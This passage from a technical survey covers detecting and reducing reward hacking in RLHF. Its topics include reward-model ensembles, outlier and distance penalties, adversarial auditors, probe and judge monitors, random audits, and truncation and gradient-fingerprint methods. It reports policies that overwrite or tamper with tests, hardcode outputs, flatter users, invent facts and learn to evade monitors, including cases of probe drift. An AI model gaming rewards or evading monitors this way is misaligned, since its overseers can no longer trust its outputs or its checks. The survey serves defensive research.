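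Optimization makes the shared error more important. Suppose that true value and all the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the variances above, and that a policy is optimized against one of five reward models by exponential tilting with t = 2. That model's average individual error rises by 1.58 while the other models' averages stay at zero, so disagreement grows. If the policy is optimized against the mean of all five scores instead, each model's average individual error rises by 0.32, and disagreement stays the same as under the SFT model. The shared error rises by an average of 0.42 in both cases. Disagreement can therefore be a sign that a policy has exploited one reward model, but it may not change when a policy exploits the average.

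Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* without assuming normal distributions. They consider the policy that is optimal for the mean score of an ensemble of reward models. As the ensemble grows, this policy's true value approaches that of the policy optimal for the models' shared reward, which may be biased.

### Helping or herding

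The classic experiment on shared errors is *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). The Google researchers pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times on preference data. The resulting 25 reward models for each size and task let them compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

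The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on comparisons like those in their training data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. For summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model was used to compare best-of-n summaries with those from the SFT model. It scored the best-of-n summaries higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had picked them, 87.3% when an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds had, and 90% when an ensemble with different pretraining seeds had. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score also declined least often with ensembles that had different pretraining seeds.

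Even so, several exploits survived in ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after reinforcement learning about half of the policy's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. A developer who counted lists or numbers would have noticed these changes, but all the reward models rewarded them.

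Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that optimization can move the policy far from that boundary, to where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way. *Position* (2025), a paper on measuring uncertainty, shows with a simple synthetic example that an ensemble's members can agree closely even where regularization makes them all miss the true curve.

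These results are less favourable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues, possibly because the labels came from a different source. In the earlier experiment, the gold model both labelled the data and judged the policies, so the labels had no systematic bias relative to the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences. They also found that PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those preferences, detected more reward hacking as a judge than the larger T5 model, which had been.

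### Discounting uncertain rewards

More recent methods reduce a response's influence on training when its reward is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with four answers to a request for a brief tip. The reward model gives a good answer 8 points and a padded, heavily formatted one 20. The four scores average 9, so GRPO makes the good answer less likely and the padded one much more likely.

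Their reward model, UARM, predicts a range for each reward instead of a single number. During training, the method multiplies a response's usual effect by

signal variance / (signal variance + this response's noise variance)

where the signal variance estimates how much true rewards vary within the group, and the noise variance comes from the width of the response's range. If the noise variance is nine times the signal variance, the response has a tenth of its usual effect.

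UARM explained 54% of the variance in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings, compared with 53% for the best rival method and 40% for an ordinary ensemble. Each figure covers the half of the test responses that the method was most certain about. These tests used existing responses, so they do not show what happens once a policy starts optimizing the reward. The width of UARM's ranges was also set using ratings from the same source as the training data. If the raters favoured padding, a padded answer could have a high reward and a narrow range.

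*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines disagreement among models with disagreement among annotators, and reduces the reward when either is high. This method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated robotics, with simulated annotators. Singha explicitly assumes that the average size of the reward's error is limited by a function of the two kinds of uncertainty. A shared bias breaks this assumption, because models and annotators can all agree on the wrong reward.

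There is also no clear best way to measure the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared two kinds of ensemble with two other methods, and none of the four was consistently best. The size of the underlying language model, and whether it had already been trained as a reward model, mattered more than the choice of method. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning.

### Searching for disagreement

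Researchers can also search for responses that reward models disagree on, to find exploits before a policy does. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) introduced Adv-RM, which trains an adversarial policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Adv-RM keeps a response if the first reward model scores it above the SFT model's average for that prompt and the disagreement has a z-score above 1.96 relative to SFT responses. Unlike adversarial reward auditing, it does not need a separate model that learns to recognize exploits.

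The researchers attacked three leading reward models and asked people to compare the adversarial responses with ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if people preferred the ordinary response but the reward model preferred the adversarial one. The success rate was 100% against a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% against Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% against Nemotron 340B. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, so these were mostly errors specific to one model, which disagreement between models can detect.

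Adding about 1,000 of these responses to the preference data as rejected answers made the reward models more robust. After two rounds of this, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF, but the whole process took three times as much computing time.

This is good evidence that disagreement catches responses far from the training data. In a test with a gold model, disagreement correlated at −0.70 with quality among the adversarial responses. Among ordinary SFT responses the correlation was only −0.05, so penalizing disagreement on those would mostly add noise. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses bad responses that all the reward models score highly. A response can also be far from the training data without causing disagreement, as the lists and the summaries without numbers show.

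### Which kinds of diversity help

Varying the fine-tuning seed across an ensemble's reward models mainly averages out individual errors. Varying the pretraining seed helps more, and using different base models may help more still. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variants of "Freedom". An ensemble containing both would reveal a bias that models from a single family would hide, but its members would also disagree about many harmless responses, which would cause false alarms.

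Mixing model families has limits, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more mistakes when they come from the same developer or have the same architecture, but also when they are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among accurate frontier judges than in their main group, even when the judges came from different companies. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), averaging judges from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families made the reward smoother but did not prevent reward hacking.

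If the bias comes from the raters, the ensemble needs different preference data. Training each model on a different random sample of the same comparisons would not help much, because every sample would contain the same preference for long answers. Training some of the models on comparisons from raters who have different habits, or who were told to ignore length, could make the models disagree about some of the long answers they would otherwise all overrate.

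Measuring the remaining bias requires evidence from outside the ensemble. A single stronger judge is not enough because random errors in its scores look exactly like an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. They recommend measures that work differently, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, since two closely related language models could easily make the same mistakes.

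## When the detector becomes part of training

A developer can use a detector only to monitor a training run, or can also act on what it flags, usually by lowering the reward of flagged responses or removing them from training. Acting on the flags makes training favour responses that earn a high reward and also pass the detector. In 2022, Pan and colleagues, who built the Polynomaly benchmark, suggested adding detectors to the training objective to get rid of unwanted behaviour, but warned that policies would then optimize against the detectors, which therefore "need to be adversarially robust". A policy trained this way resembles the adaptive adversary of robust statistics.

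### Selection for passing the detector

Suppose that 10% of a policy's responses are exploits, and that a detector flags 90% of exploits and 1% of good responses. If the developer uses the detector only to observe the policy, only about 1.1% of unflagged responses are exploits, so the lack of a flag is reassuring.

Suppose the developer penalizes every flagged response. Exploits that the detector catches become rare, but those it misses still earn their full reward, so training can make them more common. If they grow to 10% of all responses, the detector still flags about 1% of the policy's output, just as it would if there were no exploits. But 10% of the unflagged responses are now exploits, so the absence of a flag is no longer evidence that a response isn't an exploit.

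The penalty may still be worthwhile. The exploits it removes could be the most harmful, and if the detector misses only exploits that earn little reward, the policy may earn more by giving good answers. But we can't tell from a falling number of flags whether this has happened.

Penalizing a flagged response makes the policy less likely to produce it, and if the penalty's size depends on the detector's score, even a small drop in that score raises the reward. Removing the response from training neither reinforces nor discourages it, so the policy gets much less information about the detector. Exploits that the detector misses earn their full reward in both cases.

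### The best response that raises no flag

A simple case shows how much a distance limit can achieve. Let s be a response's list of features, μ and Σ the mean and covariance matrix of the SFT baseline, and wᵀs the reward, where w is a list of weights. The developer rejects every response whose Mahalanobis distance D(s) from the baseline is greater than c.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits the product of two lists of numbers by their lengths, the gain over the baseline's average reward satisfies

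wᵀ(s − μ) = (Σ^½ w)ᵀ (Σ^−½ (s − μ)) ≤ √(wᵀΣw) × D(s) ≤ c√(wᵀΣw)

One response reaches this limit exactly:

s* = μ + c Σw / √(wᵀΣw)

Its distance is c, so the detector does not flag it. It lies in the direction Σw, the same direction in which exponential tilting moves the average features.

Since √(wᵀΣw) is the standard deviation of the reward among SFT responses, the largest gain is c standard deviations. Without the limit, the gain could keep growing as optimization got stronger. The limit therefore protects against extreme exploits, including those that heavy-tailed errors make possible, provided those exploits show up in the features.

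The protection is weak when there are many features. If the developer sets the distance limit c so that 1% of ordinary responses exceed it, the best permitted response increases reward by 2.6 standard deviations with one feature, 13 with 128 features and about 66 with 4,096. A policy may be unable to write a text with the exact features of that best response. Ordinary variation also uses up much of the permitted distance, so with 128 features, a detector would flag half of a policy's responses after a shift of 6.4 standard deviations, which is still a very large increase in reward.

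The distance also says nothing about quality. If true value is a linear function of the same features, the best permitted response changes it by

c × (correlation of proxy reward and true value) × (standard deviation of true value)

with both taken from the SFT responses. The change is a gain if the correlation is positive and a loss if it is negative, but the distance is c either way.

When true value is not linear, a positive correlation does not guarantee a gain. In the worked example of quality and length, the proxy reward is q + 0.8l and the true value is q − l². With two features and a false alarm rate of 1%, c is 3.03. The permitted response with the highest proxy reward has a quality of 2.37 and a length of 1.90, so its true value is −1.22, below the SFT average of −1. Another response at the same distance, which a detector would treat identically, has a quality of 3.03 and average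 length, so its true value is 3.03.

A limit of c = 1 would work better here, because the response with the highest proxy reward would then have a true value of 0.39. But that limit would also reject 61% of the SFT model's own responses, and a developer who could not measure true value could not know that 1 was the right choice.

### A distance penalty in InfoRM

Miao and colleagues built a reward model, InfoRM, that made several conspicuous kinds of exploit stand out as outliers. They also used its distance measure, D(s), as a penalty during reinforcement learning, subtracting γD(s) from each response's reward, where γ sets the penalty's strength. They call this method IBL, for information bottleneck latent regularization.

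The same inequality gives a theoretical reason for the penalty. Suppose the reward is linear and the preference data limit how far the true weights can be from the estimated ones. Then the lowest reward a response could have under any weights within that limit is its estimated reward minus a constant times its Mahalanobis distance. Applying the penalty therefore means scoring each response with the least favourable reward function consistent with the data, which is a form of pessimism.

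This argument covers errors from having too little data, but not a bias that all the raters share, because the data would consistently support the wrong weights. The proof also assumes that the responses in the preference data come from the SFT distribution, but in the experiments Miao and colleagues used Anthropic's preference data, whose responses came from other models.

The experiments used the same four language models as the detection tests. GPT-4 compared answers from policies trained with and without the penalty. The remaining comparisons in the table were ties.

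| Model | Helpfulness: wins and losses with the penalty | Harmlessness: wins and losses with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2% and 24.2% | 39.2% and 16.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8% and 20.8% | 43.6% and 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5% and 19.4% | 42.0% and 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% and 28.1% | 34.8% and 19.6% |

The distance penalty helped most on harmlessness, where answers had gotten worse late in training with InfoRM alone. It made training more stable, and Qwen2.5-7B now beat a policy trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty by 33.9% to 27.1%, a comparison it had lost without the distance penalty. The penalty's advantage shrank when Miao and colleagues used two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt, which made reward hacking less likely.

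The distance penalty also did better than adding a KL penalty to InfoRM, especially on helpfulness, where it won between 51% and 62% of comparisons and lost at most 17%. This may be because a KL penalty discourages any change in the probabilities of words, including harmless changes of style, whereas the distance penalty discourages only changes that affect InfoRM's short list of numbers. By the same reasoning, it would not discourage an exploit that leaves those numbers unchanged.

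On harmlessness prompts with Llama2-7B, the share of outliers still rose late in training when γ was below 0.1, but not when it was 0.1 or higher. The threshold is even sharper when the reward is linear. A response at distance D can then gain at most (σ − γ)D after the penalty, where σ is the standard deviation of the SFT rewards. If γ is less than σ, moving further away always allows a larger gain, and if γ is greater, the best response is the baseline's mean. InfoRM's reward is not linear, so its threshold need not be this sharp.

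A low share of outliers is weak evidence of success here, because the penalty discourages outliers. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence, and they also favoured γ = 0.1. But GPT-4 was the only judge of quality. Its separate check for reward hacking did not cover flattery or persuasive wrong answers, so the penalty's effect on those is untested.

### Training a detector against a changing opponent

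A detector that is never updated keeps its blind spots. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (February 2026) tries to find and repair them before the real training run. In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker earns reward for responses that score highly with the reward model and that the detector, called the Auditor, wrongly classifies as genuine. The Auditor learns to recognize these responses.

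The two models take turns, so the Auditor faces an opponent that keeps changing. After a warm-up period, the Auditor learns only when the Hacker has been fooling it, which stops it from getting too far ahead. It also keeps training on a store of up to 1,000 earlier exploits that it found difficult, so that it does not forget them while learning new ones.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy with the reward

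proxy reward × A^γ

where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. With γ = 2, a response that the Auditor considers 89% likely to be genuine keeps 79% of its reward, and one that it considers 21% likely to be genuine keeps 4%. These were the average estimates for 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits that the reward model scored almost equally. Multiplying works as intended only for positive rewards, because it would raise a negative reward towards zero, so the developer has to choose the reward's zero point with this in mind.

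The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy rate comes from a test of whether the model abandons correct answers when a user disagrees. Code gaming means hardcoding expected outputs or tampering with tests. Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues' method, finds exploits through disagreement between reward models. The "retrained reward model" learned from the Hacker's responses but had no Auditor.

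| Measure | SFT model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Adv-RM | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Problems solved on held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

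The Auditor reduced sycophancy and code gaming by more than Adv-RM did, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The other two models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, gave similar results. The researchers attribute the advantage over Adv-RM to biases that its reward models share, which disagreement between them cannot reveal. The retrained reward model learned from the same exploits as the Auditor but had higher rates of sycophancy and code gaming, which suggests that the Auditor itself contributed to the reduction. Even with the Auditor, code gaming was almost five times as common as in the SFT model.

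The method may be weak against padding, but this weakness did not appear in the experiment, where answers ended up only slightly longer than the SFT model's. The researchers also built a test in which exploits, but not genuine responses, differed from rejected answers in the direction that raters preferred. The Auditor's average AUROC fell only from 82% to 79%, so it had learned more than that direction.

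The Auditor was much less effective against exploits it was not trained on. In a separate comparison, ordinary reinforcement learning produced code gaming in 61.3% of cases. An Auditor trained on code gaming reduced this to 19.6%, but one trained on sycophancy reduced it only to 48.2%, and one trained on length only to 51.6%. Auditors transferred better between sycophancy and length, with AUROCs of 75% to 77%. Transfer between code gaming and either of the other two was close to chance, with AUROCs of 55% to 62%.

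The researchers also knew about all three kinds of exploit in advance. They checked the Auditor's examples of good responses with task-specific measures of correctness, which a developer might not have for open-ended questions. They acknowledge that errors in the preference data may require other remedies. The Auditor stays frozen during the second stage. The researchers expect ordinary training to put less pressure on it than the Hacker did, but a policy that is more capable or trained for longer could still find exploits that the Hacker missed.

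### Monitors with and without predictable errors

In November 2026, Wong, Engels and Nanda published a more detailed study of monitors in training, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems that it could also pass by overwriting the tests. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, which changed the order of the training data. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run.

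One kind of monitor was a probe that read the policy's internal activations and had been trained on examples of deception in other settings. The other was a larger language model that judged the policy's answers. When a monitor flagged a response, the policy lost as much reward as it would have earned for a correct solution. In most runs, the policy learned to cheat while evading the monitor.

To test whether the monitors were too inaccurate, Wong and colleagues simulated others by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. A policy can learn to exploit a real monitor because the monitor makes consistent mistakes on particular kinds of response, while random errors have no pattern to learn. This agrees with Gupta and Joshi's review of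 verifier errors.

The rewards help explain why 90% accuracy was enough. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points, or 0.5 if the monitor caught it, so at 90% accuracy it earned 0.8 on average. Trying to solve the problem earned about 1.25, allowing for failed attempts and false alarms. By this arithmetic, cheating becomes the better option once accuracy falls below about 83%. A monitor that is accurate enough at the start can therefore stop deterring cheating if its accuracy declines during training.

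Accuracy before training was also a poor guide when choosing a judge. Four language models were about equally accurate on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge later solved 19.4% of problems when they could not cheat, compared with 12.7% for policies trained with Qwen3 235B.

Making honest reward easier for the policy to earn also reduced cheating. On problems that Qwen3-4B could solve 49% of the time before training, instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs led to cheating, and the cheating began about 70 steps later on average. Wu and Tang had likewise found that a shortage of honest reward caused cheating to return.

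### A probe that drifted while hacking stayed low

Wong and colleagues then trained a probe on examples of the actual exploit from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a monitor, cheating never took hold. It also stayed suppressed in seven runs with new seeds, so the probe was a complete success by the usual measure.

They also checked whether the probe still worked as before. They compared its scores for the same text on the trained policy's activations and on the original model's, and called the difference representation drift. On the probe's 0-to-1 scale, the average drift was 0.0 in the three repeated runs but −0.32 in the seven new runs. A response that the probe would once have scored 0.7 would now score about 0.38 on average. The drift in the new runs was at least as large as with the original probe (−0.24), which had failed to prevent cheating.

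A developer who tracked only the rate of cheating would not have noticed this change, because the policy was not exploiting the tests. But the probe had become less able to recognize an exploit if one appeared later. Its low scores partly reflected the change in the policy's activations, so they were weaker evidence of good behaviour than they would have been before training. Comparing them with scores from a saved copy of the original model revealed the problem, and a developer could make the same comparison during training. Using the saved copy for all monitoring would prevent this kind of drift, but training would still favour exploits that the probe misses.

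Wong and colleagues found a trade-off in the strength of the penalty. When the average penalty was larger relative to the rest of the reward early in training, cheating was less common (a correlation of −0.65), but the probe drifted more. With a penalty twice the usual size that also increased with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers. Small or infrequent penalties did not prevent cheating.

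When the monitor was a probe, dropping flagged responses eliminated drift and so preserved the probe's accuracy. Policies still learned to cheat in ways the probe had never been able to detect. With a language model as the judge, dropping responses had no advantage over penalizing them.

### Sycophancy and invented facts

To see whether these lessons applied elsewhere, Wong and colleagues combined several changes in two further environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to flag more responses, replaced the hardest tasks with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or a probe that dropped responses instead of penalizing them.

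In the first environment, the policy answered medical questions and could earn half the usual reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved probe reduced this agreement by 22.4 percentage points, and the improved judge reduced it by 23.2. Both brought it down to the level of a policy trained without the faulty reward, with little or no loss of accuracy.

The second environment rewarded short biographies for their detail, accuracy and quality, but gave detail double weight. Without a monitor, the policy invented facts. The researchers defined reward hacking as making many claims with fewer than 20% of them supported by Wikipedia. The improved judge eliminated reward hacking by that definition, reducing its rate by 86.2 percentage points. However, Wikipedia supported only 32% of the claims made under the improved judge, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% when detail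 had normal weight.

The improved probe reduced reward hacking by only 9 points. It was trained on a different set of invented facts and detected 68% of those, but only about 30% of the ones that appeared during the model's training. An unknown exploit would be even harder to detect, because Wong and colleagues chose this probe for the kind of error they expected and set its threshold using examples from the environment.

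## Checks that work when exploits are common

Wong and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia. This works equally well whether one biography in a hundred contains invented facts or all of them do, because it doesn't compare the biographies with one another. Several other methods have the same advantage. They use people's verdicts on a random sample of responses, deliberate changes to a response or prompt, or evidence of how the model reached its answer. A further group tries to predict how exploits will spread.

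### Random audits

In a random audit, the developer randomly samples responses from the policy and an earlier model. Careful judges approve or reject each response without knowing which model wrote it, and the developer then tests whether the approval rate differs between the two models.

The number of responses required follows from the usual test for comparing two proportions, which *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) used to work out how small an effect its experiments on language models could detect. Suppose the true approval rates are p₁ and p₂, and the judges read n responses from each model. The difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of

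√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

At the 5% level, the test raises an alarm if the measured difference exceeds 1.960 standard errors. For it to do so 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.842 standard errors larger still, or 2.802 in total. Solving for n gives

n = 2.802² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in approval from 80% to 75% requires 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 responses from each model. If a judge needs ten minutes per response, the audit takes about 360 hours.

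The formula doesn't depend on what the exploits look like, and the audit takes less work as they become more common. Suppose an exploit lowers the chance of approval from 80% to 40% in the responses that contain it. The last column of the table gives the highest z-score that a tight cluster of such responses could have if the detector used the policy's own output as its baseline.

| Share of responses with the exploit | Approval rate | Responses needed from each model | Ceiling on the exploits' z-score |
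|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78% | 6,500 | 4.4 |
| 12.5% | 75% | 1,090 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 70% | 290 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 60% | 80 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 40% | 20 | 0 |

An audit is a poor way to find rare exploits, the kind outlier detectors catch best. The sample also has to be random, because if the judges read only what a detector has flagged, the audit will miss whatever the detector misses.

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that prompts on which both models pass or both fail don't show which is better, so the required sample depends on how often the verdicts differ. If they differ on 15% of prompts, about 470 prompts are enough to detect a five-point fall. But according to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), three of five common formulas and software tools invite a mistake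 that halves the sample. In its example, 1,028 prompts are needed to detect the difference between approval rates of 65% and 60%, and an audit with half as many would detect it only about 51% of the time.

If there are few prompts, the models can answer each one several times. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

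An audit's result also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. In the worked example of quality and length, an audit at t = 1.56 would show no change from the SFT model, although the policy had improved and then lost the whole gain. Comparing each checkpoint with the best earlier one would reveal the loss, but repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. Twenty independent audits of unchanged models would produce at least one significant difference 64% of the time.

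### When the judges make mistakes

An audit inherits its judges' errors. If θ is the true share of good responses, and the judges approve a share s of good responses and a share f of bad ones, the measured approval rate is

θs + (1 − θ)f

If s is 90% and f is 30%, a fall in θ from 80% to 75% lowers measured approval only from 78% to 75%. Detecting the drop then takes about 3,100 responses from each model instead of 1,090.

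*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reversing the formula:

θ = (measured approval − f) / (s − f)

The developer estimates s and f from a calibration set, a sample of responses whose correct verdicts are known. This works if the judges are equally reliable on both models, but reinforcement learning can make bad responses more convincing, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Suppose that θ falls from 80% to 75% while f rises from 30% to 50%. Measured approval then rises from 78% to 80%, so the audit shows an improvement. Correcting the 80% with the old error rates gives 83%, which is even further from the true 75%. The developer needs the new error rates to recover the true value.

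*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the main risk of sharing one calibration set between models. Using separate sets avoids it but requires correct verdicts for a sample of the new policy's responses, and the corrected estimates are unstable when the sets are small. The audit therefore needs a slower, better check than ordinary approval, such as held-out tests for programs or an expert with time to look up the evidence. Without such a check, a larger sample only measures the judges' preferences more precisely.

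### Changing one feature at a time

A developer can also test the reward model or judge directly, by changing one feature of a response and seeing whether the score changes. The score should depend on features that matter, such as key facts, and not on those that don't, such as formatting. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) applies this idea to reinforcement learning and language models.

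*RubricRobustness* applies the second kind of change to AI graders that mark answers against long lists of expert criteria. It damages already-scored answers by reversing statements, deleting parts or adding irrelevant text. *EST-PRM* (2026) extends stress tests to reward models that score each step of a solution. It varies the structure of the reasoning without changing whether the final answer is correct.

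These tests compare two versions of the same response, so they work even when every response contains the exploit. In the example of quality and length, at t = 2 the average reward has risen by 3.28 and length has increased by 1.6 standard deviations. If an editor could undo the increase in length without changing quality, the average reward would fall by 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28. Length therefore accounts for 39% of the gain, and a modest sample of edited responses would be enough to show this.

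However, length accounts for the same 39% at t = 0.78, where the policy is at its best. The test shows that the reward model rewards length too much, but the developer still needs an audit to find when the extra length starts to outweigh the gain in quality.

The developer must also guess which feature to change, and it is often hard to change that feature alone. Cutting a 230-token answer to 100 tokens may remove useful information, so a lower score would be correct. Invented evidence is easier to test for. A developer could replace true statistics in arguments with false ones, and if the judge's verdict never changes, the judge is not checking statistics.

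The same approach can expose a policy that depends on a loophole. Suppose a prompt accidentally contains the answer to a problem. The developer can replace that answer with a wrong one and run the policy again. If the policy solves the problem only when the leaked answer is right, it is probably copying. This counterfactual test gives nearly direct evidence of an exploit, but only for a loophole the developer already knows about. Researchers therefore use it mainly to label data for testing other methods.

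### How early the answer appears

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can look sound even when the answer came from a shortcut. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) assume that a model usually exploits a loophole because this is easier than solving the problem. If so, a model that exploits a loophole should be able to earn the reward long before its reasoning ends.

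Their truncation method cuts the reasoning off at several points and forces the model to answer immediately. (Its acronym, TRACE, is also the name of Deshpande and colleagues' unrelated benchmark of coding sessions.) For mathematics problems, the researchers sampled five answers at each point and averaged the proxy reward. They plotted this average against the share of the reasoning kept and used the area under the curve as the score. A model that can earn the reward from the start has an area close to 1, while one that needs nearly all of its reasoning has an area close to 0. The method counts a response as a hack if its score is above the average for the initial policy, before reinforcement learning.

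To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and programming problems with deliberate loopholes. One loophole put the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. Another was a verifier that accepted any negative number. One model worked through a puzzle about arranging books, arrived at 115,200, and then answered −115,200. Its reasoning looked almost the same as in an honest attempt, but when the researchers cut the reasoning short, the model was already giving negative answers.

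The baseline for the truncation method was a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for cheating. Both were scored by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks caught. (If half of the responses are hacks, flagging everything gives an F1 of 67%.) With a 3-billion-parameter policy and leaked answers, the truncation method scored nearly 100% on mathematics, against about 70% for the larger model. On programming, it scored about 60%, while the larger model scored below 10%. When only about a quarter of the mathematics problems contained a leaked answer, the truncation method still scored above 80%.

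KL divergence and reasoning length would not have helped detect the hacking, because both changed similarly in a model that learned to hack and in one trained without the loophole.

The method can also point to an unknown loophole. Wang, Joshi and colleagues split responses into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model correctly identified the disguised problem numbers.

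The truncation method needs no labels, but it needs a clean baseline. If the initial policy already hacks, its average score is too high and the method misses later hacks, much as contamination causes masking. The researchers suggest setting the threshold using a small set of problems known to have no loopholes. The method can also raise false alarms, because some models keep reasoning after they find the right answer. It is unsuitable for multiple-choice questions and other problems where a model can guess, and it cannot score a response with no reasoning. In one programming experiment, the smallest model learned to skip its reasoning, so the researchers had to exclude that model.

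Hacks that take effort are another gap, but reading the model's reasoning may catch them. When the researchers disguised the leaked answer as a multi-step calculation, the model had to write the steps down, and the larger reader caught more hacks. The researchers did not test penalizing high scores during training, but they expect the policy would then learn hacks that appear only at the end of its reasoning.

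### Gradient fingerprints

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) examine how training on a response would change the model. The gradient of a response is the direction in which the parameters would move to make that response more likely. If honest solutions and hacks rely on different internal computations, their gradients should point in different directions, even when the texts look alike.

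A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so the researchers reduce it. They choose the five layers that change the model's internal representation most, attach a small set of extra parameters to each, and calculate the gradient for only those extra parameters. They then use a random projection to compress each gradient into a fingerprint of 1,024 numbers, and rescale the fingerprints to the same magnitude. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides the fingerprints into two groups.

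At this stage the groups are unlabelled. Moya and colleagues proved that a training record, even one that includes the gradients, is not enough to determine whether accepted answers are hacks. An inspector therefore reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and looks for signs of cheating, without knowing what the loophole is. The group in which more of these responses look honest is labelled good, and each remaining response is scored by its distance from the two centres. The label does not depend on which group is larger, so hacks can be the majority without being treated as normal.

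The researchers used GPT-5.3 as the inspector. On multiple-choice logic questions, where the hack was to guess the answer and invent the reasoning, the method's F1 was about 80%, compared with about 60% for the truncation method and 40% for a language model that read the reasoning. On programming problems with a leaked solution, the three methods scored about 80%, 60% and 10%. On mathematics, the fingerprints also worked at the earliest checkpoints, before hacking became dominant.

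However, the inspector was too lenient. On the programming problems, it judged nearly all the responses it read from the good group to be honest. Counterfactual tests found that only 55% to 59% of that group's responses were honest, compared with about 9% of the other group's. The inspector had correctly identified the better group, but a developer who accepted its verdicts on individual responses would have badly underestimated the amount of hacking.

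The method also gets worse when hacks make up more than about 90% of responses, because k-means tends to form groups of similar size and starts to split the hacks between them. On the logic questions, a third cluster appeared late in training, and two groups could not represent it. If every response is a hack, there is no good group to find. Wang, Pham and colleagues consider this less important in practice, since they designed the method to catch hacking early.

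The researchers also used the fingerprints to clean training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new responses, and kept those with correct final answers. They then removed suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table gives the resulting accuracy, which for mathematics and programming counts only answers that passed the counterfactual test.

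| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| More reinforcement learning instead | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned after filtering by truncation | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned after filtering by fingerprints | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Trained without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

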